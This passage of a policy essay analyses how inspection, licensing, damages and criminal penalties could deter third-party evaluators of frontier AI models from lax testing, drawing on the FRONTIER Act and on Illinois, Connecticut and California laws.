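Suppose somebody checks evaluators' work and discovers a lax evaluation with probability m, and discovery costs the evaluator its whole stake. Rigour then pays if

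m × B ≥ c + g

In the trillion-dollar example, the evaluator has $50 million at stake and gains $2 million from laxity, so m must be at least 4%. This minimum does not depend on how large or rare the catastrophe is. If only a catastrophe could expose the evaluator, it would need to have $20 billion at stake.

An inspector who recognises half of the lax evaluations they check has to check 8% of all evaluations to have a 4% chance of catching any given lax one. This assumes that exposure ruins the evaluator. If the evaluator would lose only a fifth of its stake, the inspector has to check 40%. The smaller loss is a realistic possibility, because clients may overlook a failed inspection when nobody has been hurt. Letting the inspector revoke the evaluator's licence helps, since an evaluator barred from working loses most of the value of its reputation.

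Checking is cheap compared with the potential harm. Even if each check costs $2 million, checking 8% of evaluations adds an average of $160,000 per evaluation. In the example, careful work saves society an expected $100 million per evaluation.

How much an evaluator can lose still matters, though far less than before. If inspectors catch 20% of lax evaluations, an evaluator needs to have $10 million to lose before it will be careful. An evaluator with less than $2 million to lose would be lax even if inspectors caught it every time. On their own, minimum asset requirements do little about rare catastrophes, but they could work well alongside inspections if the evaluator had to forfeit a deposit when inspectors found lax work.

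If inspectors wrongly condemn 3% of careful evaluations, they have to catch 7% of lax ones, because only the difference between these rates gives an evaluator a reason to be careful.

### What an inspector has to know

Repeating an evaluation to see whether its conclusion was right is a poor check when danger is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous and a lax evaluator clears all of them. An inspector who repeats one of its evaluations perfectly will confirm the result 999 times in 1,000. The chance of exposing the evaluator is at most 0.1%, which makes rigour worth only $50,000 to it. To avoid this problem, inspectors have to judge how well the evaluator worked, whatever it concluded.

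Skipped tests are the easiest failure to find, because an inspector can compare the evaluator's plan with the logs of what it ran. Half-hearted testing is harder to recognise. An evaluator can spend two days trying to get around a model's safeguards without trying anything clever, and only someone skilled at this work would notice. An inspector could give the same model to a second team and compare the findings, or plant a known weakness in a test model and see whether the evaluator finds it. To catch a conclusion that is more favourable than the evidence supports, the inspector needs the raw results, the earlier drafts and the correspondence with the developer.

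The inspector also needs the version of the model that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks, so a conclusion that was sound at the time may look careless later.

Security rules can prevent an auditor from keeping evidence of its work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires annual audits from 2028, lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and bar the auditor from copying or keeping documents. The developer must keep the full audit report, but the auditor may have no working papers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no Illinois state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Officials might still obtain it in an investigation.

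How much expertise an inspector needs depends on the type of evaluation. Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own published safety plan, and another auditor could recheck much of that from documents. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants a more ambitious evaluation, which its Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares to crash-testing a product. Such tests would tell the public more than a compliance audit, but they would be harder to inspect because nobody has agreed on how severe they should be.

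Any inspection also tempts evaluators to try to satisfy the inspector rather than test well. If inspectors count tests, an evaluator can run hundreds of easy ones and skip the difficult one. Staff who know what really happened may be the best source of information, provided they can speak safely.

### Supervisors and licences

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be a nonprofit so that it could move as fast as the private sector, but the government would give final approval to its standards.

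They also recommend an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties, so that a team skilled at computer security could not pass itself off as expert in biological weapons. They propose giving auditors some legal protection for work done in good faith, if they follow established best practices. An auditor that could lose this protection would have slightly more at stake.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. An applicant for a licence would propose its own methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate.

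The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence from the AI industry or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to pose risks that outweighed its benefits, even if the model had harmed nobody. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This rule would encourage IVOs to report problems, but an IVO could abuse it by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make its reports much less useful.

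The bill would give the Under Secretary good tools for detecting lax assessments. Each report would have to describe the methods used and any limits on access. It would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the final version before officials saw it. The IVO and the developer would have to keep the supporting material for five years and hand it over on request. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce the findings of an earlier one.

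Connecticut will try a smaller version under its General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which creates a voluntary pilot for at most five IVOs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's consumer protection commissioner may withdraw an IVO's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods.

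The short pilot weakens the threat of losing approval. An IVO that made $5 million a year from the programme, and expected nothing afterwards, would have about $12 million at stake at the start. To deter a $2 million gain from laxity, inspectors would then have to catch 16% of lax evaluations, and more as the end approached. An IVO that hoped to win work elsewhere would have more to lose. Officials may also be reluctant to close an IVO when there are few others to turn to, just as clients of the largest audit firms have few alternatives.

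Langenbucher's proposals aim mainly to reduce an AI gatekeeper's temptation to be lenient. The gatekeeper would need accreditation and would have to meet independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Its client would also need something like an audit committee, the part of a company's board that deals with its financial auditor. The committee's members would have to understand the technology and the law well enough to translate between engineers and lawyers. If the committee could choose the evaluator, managers who want to release a model would find it harder to reward leniency. The committee would still belong to the developer, so the evaluator would still gain something from being lenient, though less than before.

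### Would a government that can police evaluators still need them?

Weil objects that licensing private verifiers depends on government expertise in AI, which supporters of private verification say is too limited for direct regulation. A public body would have to catch lenient verifiers, which takes enough expertise to overrule specialists and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If a government had such a body, Weil argues, it would have little reason to hire private verifiers.

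Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, calls such systems regulatory markets, and Dean Ball compares his own version to bank supervision. Supporters mainly argue that private verifiers can keep up with the speed of AI development. As Weil describes their case, these verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and competition pushes them to keep their standards current. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason, because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

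A better reply to Weil is that checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work. If private evaluators employed 500 experts and inspectors repeated 8% of their evaluations, the government would need about 40 experts. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than twice that many technical staff. A supervisor can also compare several evaluators' work on similar models and learn new methods from the best evaluators. Bank supervisors do something like this when they review how banks make loans without deciding who gets one.

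This answers Weil's point about expertise fairly well, but not the point about independence. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be a political appointee chosen by the Secretary of Commerce, and would supervise the evaluators of companies worth more than a trillion dollars. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, but nobody would have the same duty to check the Under Secretary's independence.

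Some supporters also promise more accountability than inspection can provide. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes." That is reasonable for common harms such as leaks of users' data, but for a catastrophe that happens once in 2,500 years, good and bad verifiers will have the same record for generations.

### Damages for near misses

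A court could also punish a company when a catastrophe almost happens. Weil has long argued for punitive damages, which go beyond the harm actually done, in cases where a developer's practices nearly caused a catastrophe. The award would be large enough to make the developer bear the cost of the risk it took. For a given type of catastrophe, that means

damages per near miss = H ÷ number of near misses per catastrophe

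If near misses are 100 times as common as a $1 trillion catastrophe, the penalty for each near miss should be $10 billion. A developer as large as OpenAI might be able to pay that. If careful testing lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and prevented near misses in the same proportion, it would lower the probability of a near miss by 1 in 100. The testing would then save the developer an expected $100 million in penalties, which equals its value to society.

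An evaluator with $50 million at stake can't pay $10 billion. The most it can lose for a near miss is the $50 million, so lowering the chance of a near miss by one percentage point is worth $500,000 to it. That is a hundred times the $5,000 in the original example, but still less than the $2 million it gains from laxity. Near misses would have to be 400 times as common as catastrophes before careful work paid. Larger awards would make no difference to this evaluator, so damages would have to influence its work through the developer that hires it.

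Courts would find the sum very hard to calculate. Nobody knows, for example, how many breaches like the one at Hugging Face would happen for each catastrophe. If the right number is 10 instead of 100, the damages should be $100 billion. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $10 million of damage could then rarely justify more than about $90 million in punitive damages. Congress could set fines for near misses instead, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

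The biggest danger is that developers would hide near misses instead of preventing them. A developer facing a $10 billion award would have a strong reason to keep fewer records, describe incidents vaguely and avoid thorough evaluators. A lenient evaluator would become more valuable to it, which would raise g. If developers hid half of all near misses, courts would have to double the award to keep the expected payment the same, which would give developers more reason to hide the rest.

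Penalties for failing to report are much too small to counter this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and could be fined up to $1 million for each day it broke the rule. Even at the maximum rate, the fines would take about 27 years to reach $10 billion.

Aviation takes almost the opposite approach. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives investigators many more reports to learn from. A compromise for AI would be to punish concealed near misses severely and honestly reported ones lightly. That would give evaluators and officials better information, but it would remove much of the incentive that Weil wants the damages to provide.

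### Safety rules, prison and public testing

A government can also require careful work directly. It could ban the release of a model until an evaluator has had three months of full access, or specify tests that every evaluator must run. Such a rule binds even a firm with no assets, if officials can stop the release. The drawback in Shavell's 1983 model of liability and regulation is that officials know less than firms do about particular dangers and the cost of reducing them, so a single rule will be too strict for some firms and too weak for others. Shavell concluded that regulation and liability generally work better together than either does alone.

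Officials' ignorance is a bigger problem when the technology changes every few months. A required list of tests could be out of date before the next model appears, and an evaluator that completed the list could still claim it had been careful. Simple rules about access and time would stay useful longer than detailed ones, but they would do less to make evaluators use that time well.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that violated the order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The power depends on good evaluation, because the Secretary can't suspend a model for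 a danger the IVO never looked for.

Criminal punishment can deter an evaluator's staff even if they have little money at stake, because they can go to prison. Shavell's main reservation is that prison is costly for society, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. He would therefore keep prison for cases where fines can't deter people, such as when they couldn't pay a large enough fine.

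The threat of prison deters little, however, if prosecution follows only after a rare catastrophe. Suppose the person who signs an evaluation would give up $1 million to avoid a prison sentence. If laxity raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, avoiding that added risk of prison is worth $100 to the signer. If inspectors instead have a 4% chance of exposing a false statement, and exposure leads to prison, avoiding the risk is worth $40,000. The FRONTIER Act would require a named official at the IVO to certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. American law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the federal government about something important, so a signer who knew that a report was false could probably go to prison.

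Criminal law works much less well against an evaluator that sincerely believed its poor tests were good enough. Prosecutors would have to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, in a field where experts still disagree about what careful work involves. The homicide case over the Brumadinho dam had produced no verdict six years after the collapse, even though investigators had the inspectors' e-mails. Harsh punishment for honest mistakes could also drive good people out of AI evaluation, where they are already hard to hire.

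Another option is for the government to do the testing itself, since a public evaluator has no client to please. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release.

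A public institute still has reasons to be lax. A small budget discourages rigour much as a high cost of rigour does, and ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may prefer reassuring results. The institute may therefore be most useful as a check on private evaluators. It could repeat a random selection of their evaluations, which would raise the chance of exposing lax work without requiring the government to test every model.

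### What current laws provide

None of the American laws and bills on AI audits combines strong inspection with a large penalty for a lax evaluator. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, still showed it in House committees in September 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. It would forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important but sets no fine for this, so the main threat to an IVO is losing its licence. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those who died, could sue only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue an IVO for property damage, even if the misconduct was willful.

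The case for some immunity is reasonable, since few organisations would apply for a licence if one lawsuit could bankrupt them. Immunity hardly changes a small evaluator's incentives, because most of what it could lose is its reputation. But a big accounting network has billions of dollars that it might otherwise lose in court, and immunity would protect almost all of that money. Immunity would also prevent many of the lawsuits that expose internal e-mails.

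Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. A developer that fails to have an audit can owe up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no fine for a careless auditor and creates no licence that the auditor could lose. It doesn't give auditors immunity, so other laws on negligence still apply to them.

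In Connecticut, a developer can use an IVO's approval as evidence when someone sues it over an injury or property damage, but not when the state takes it to court. The developer also can't use the approval if it acted recklessly or misled the IVO.

| Law | What a lax evaluator could lose under it | Must evaluators carry insurance? | Are evaluators immune from lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Its licence | No | Yes, over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures people |
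| Connecticut pilot, from July 2027 | Its place in the pilot | No | No |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No specific penalty | No | No |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed an early version of California's SB 813 that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a private organisation had certified. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on September 9. The law creates a voluntary system under a state agency, which will set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. His office's summary of the law doesn't mention immunity.

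CIO Dive reported that the governor signed a second bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a summary published by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and may not punish their own employees for whistleblowing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Protecting whistleblowers is an easy way to make it more likely that somebody reveals an auditor's lax work.

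The FRONTIER Act could displace much of this if Congress passes it as introduced. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The bill contains a similar annual audit. As in Illinois, the developer could restrict the auditor's notes, but it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any report it redacted.
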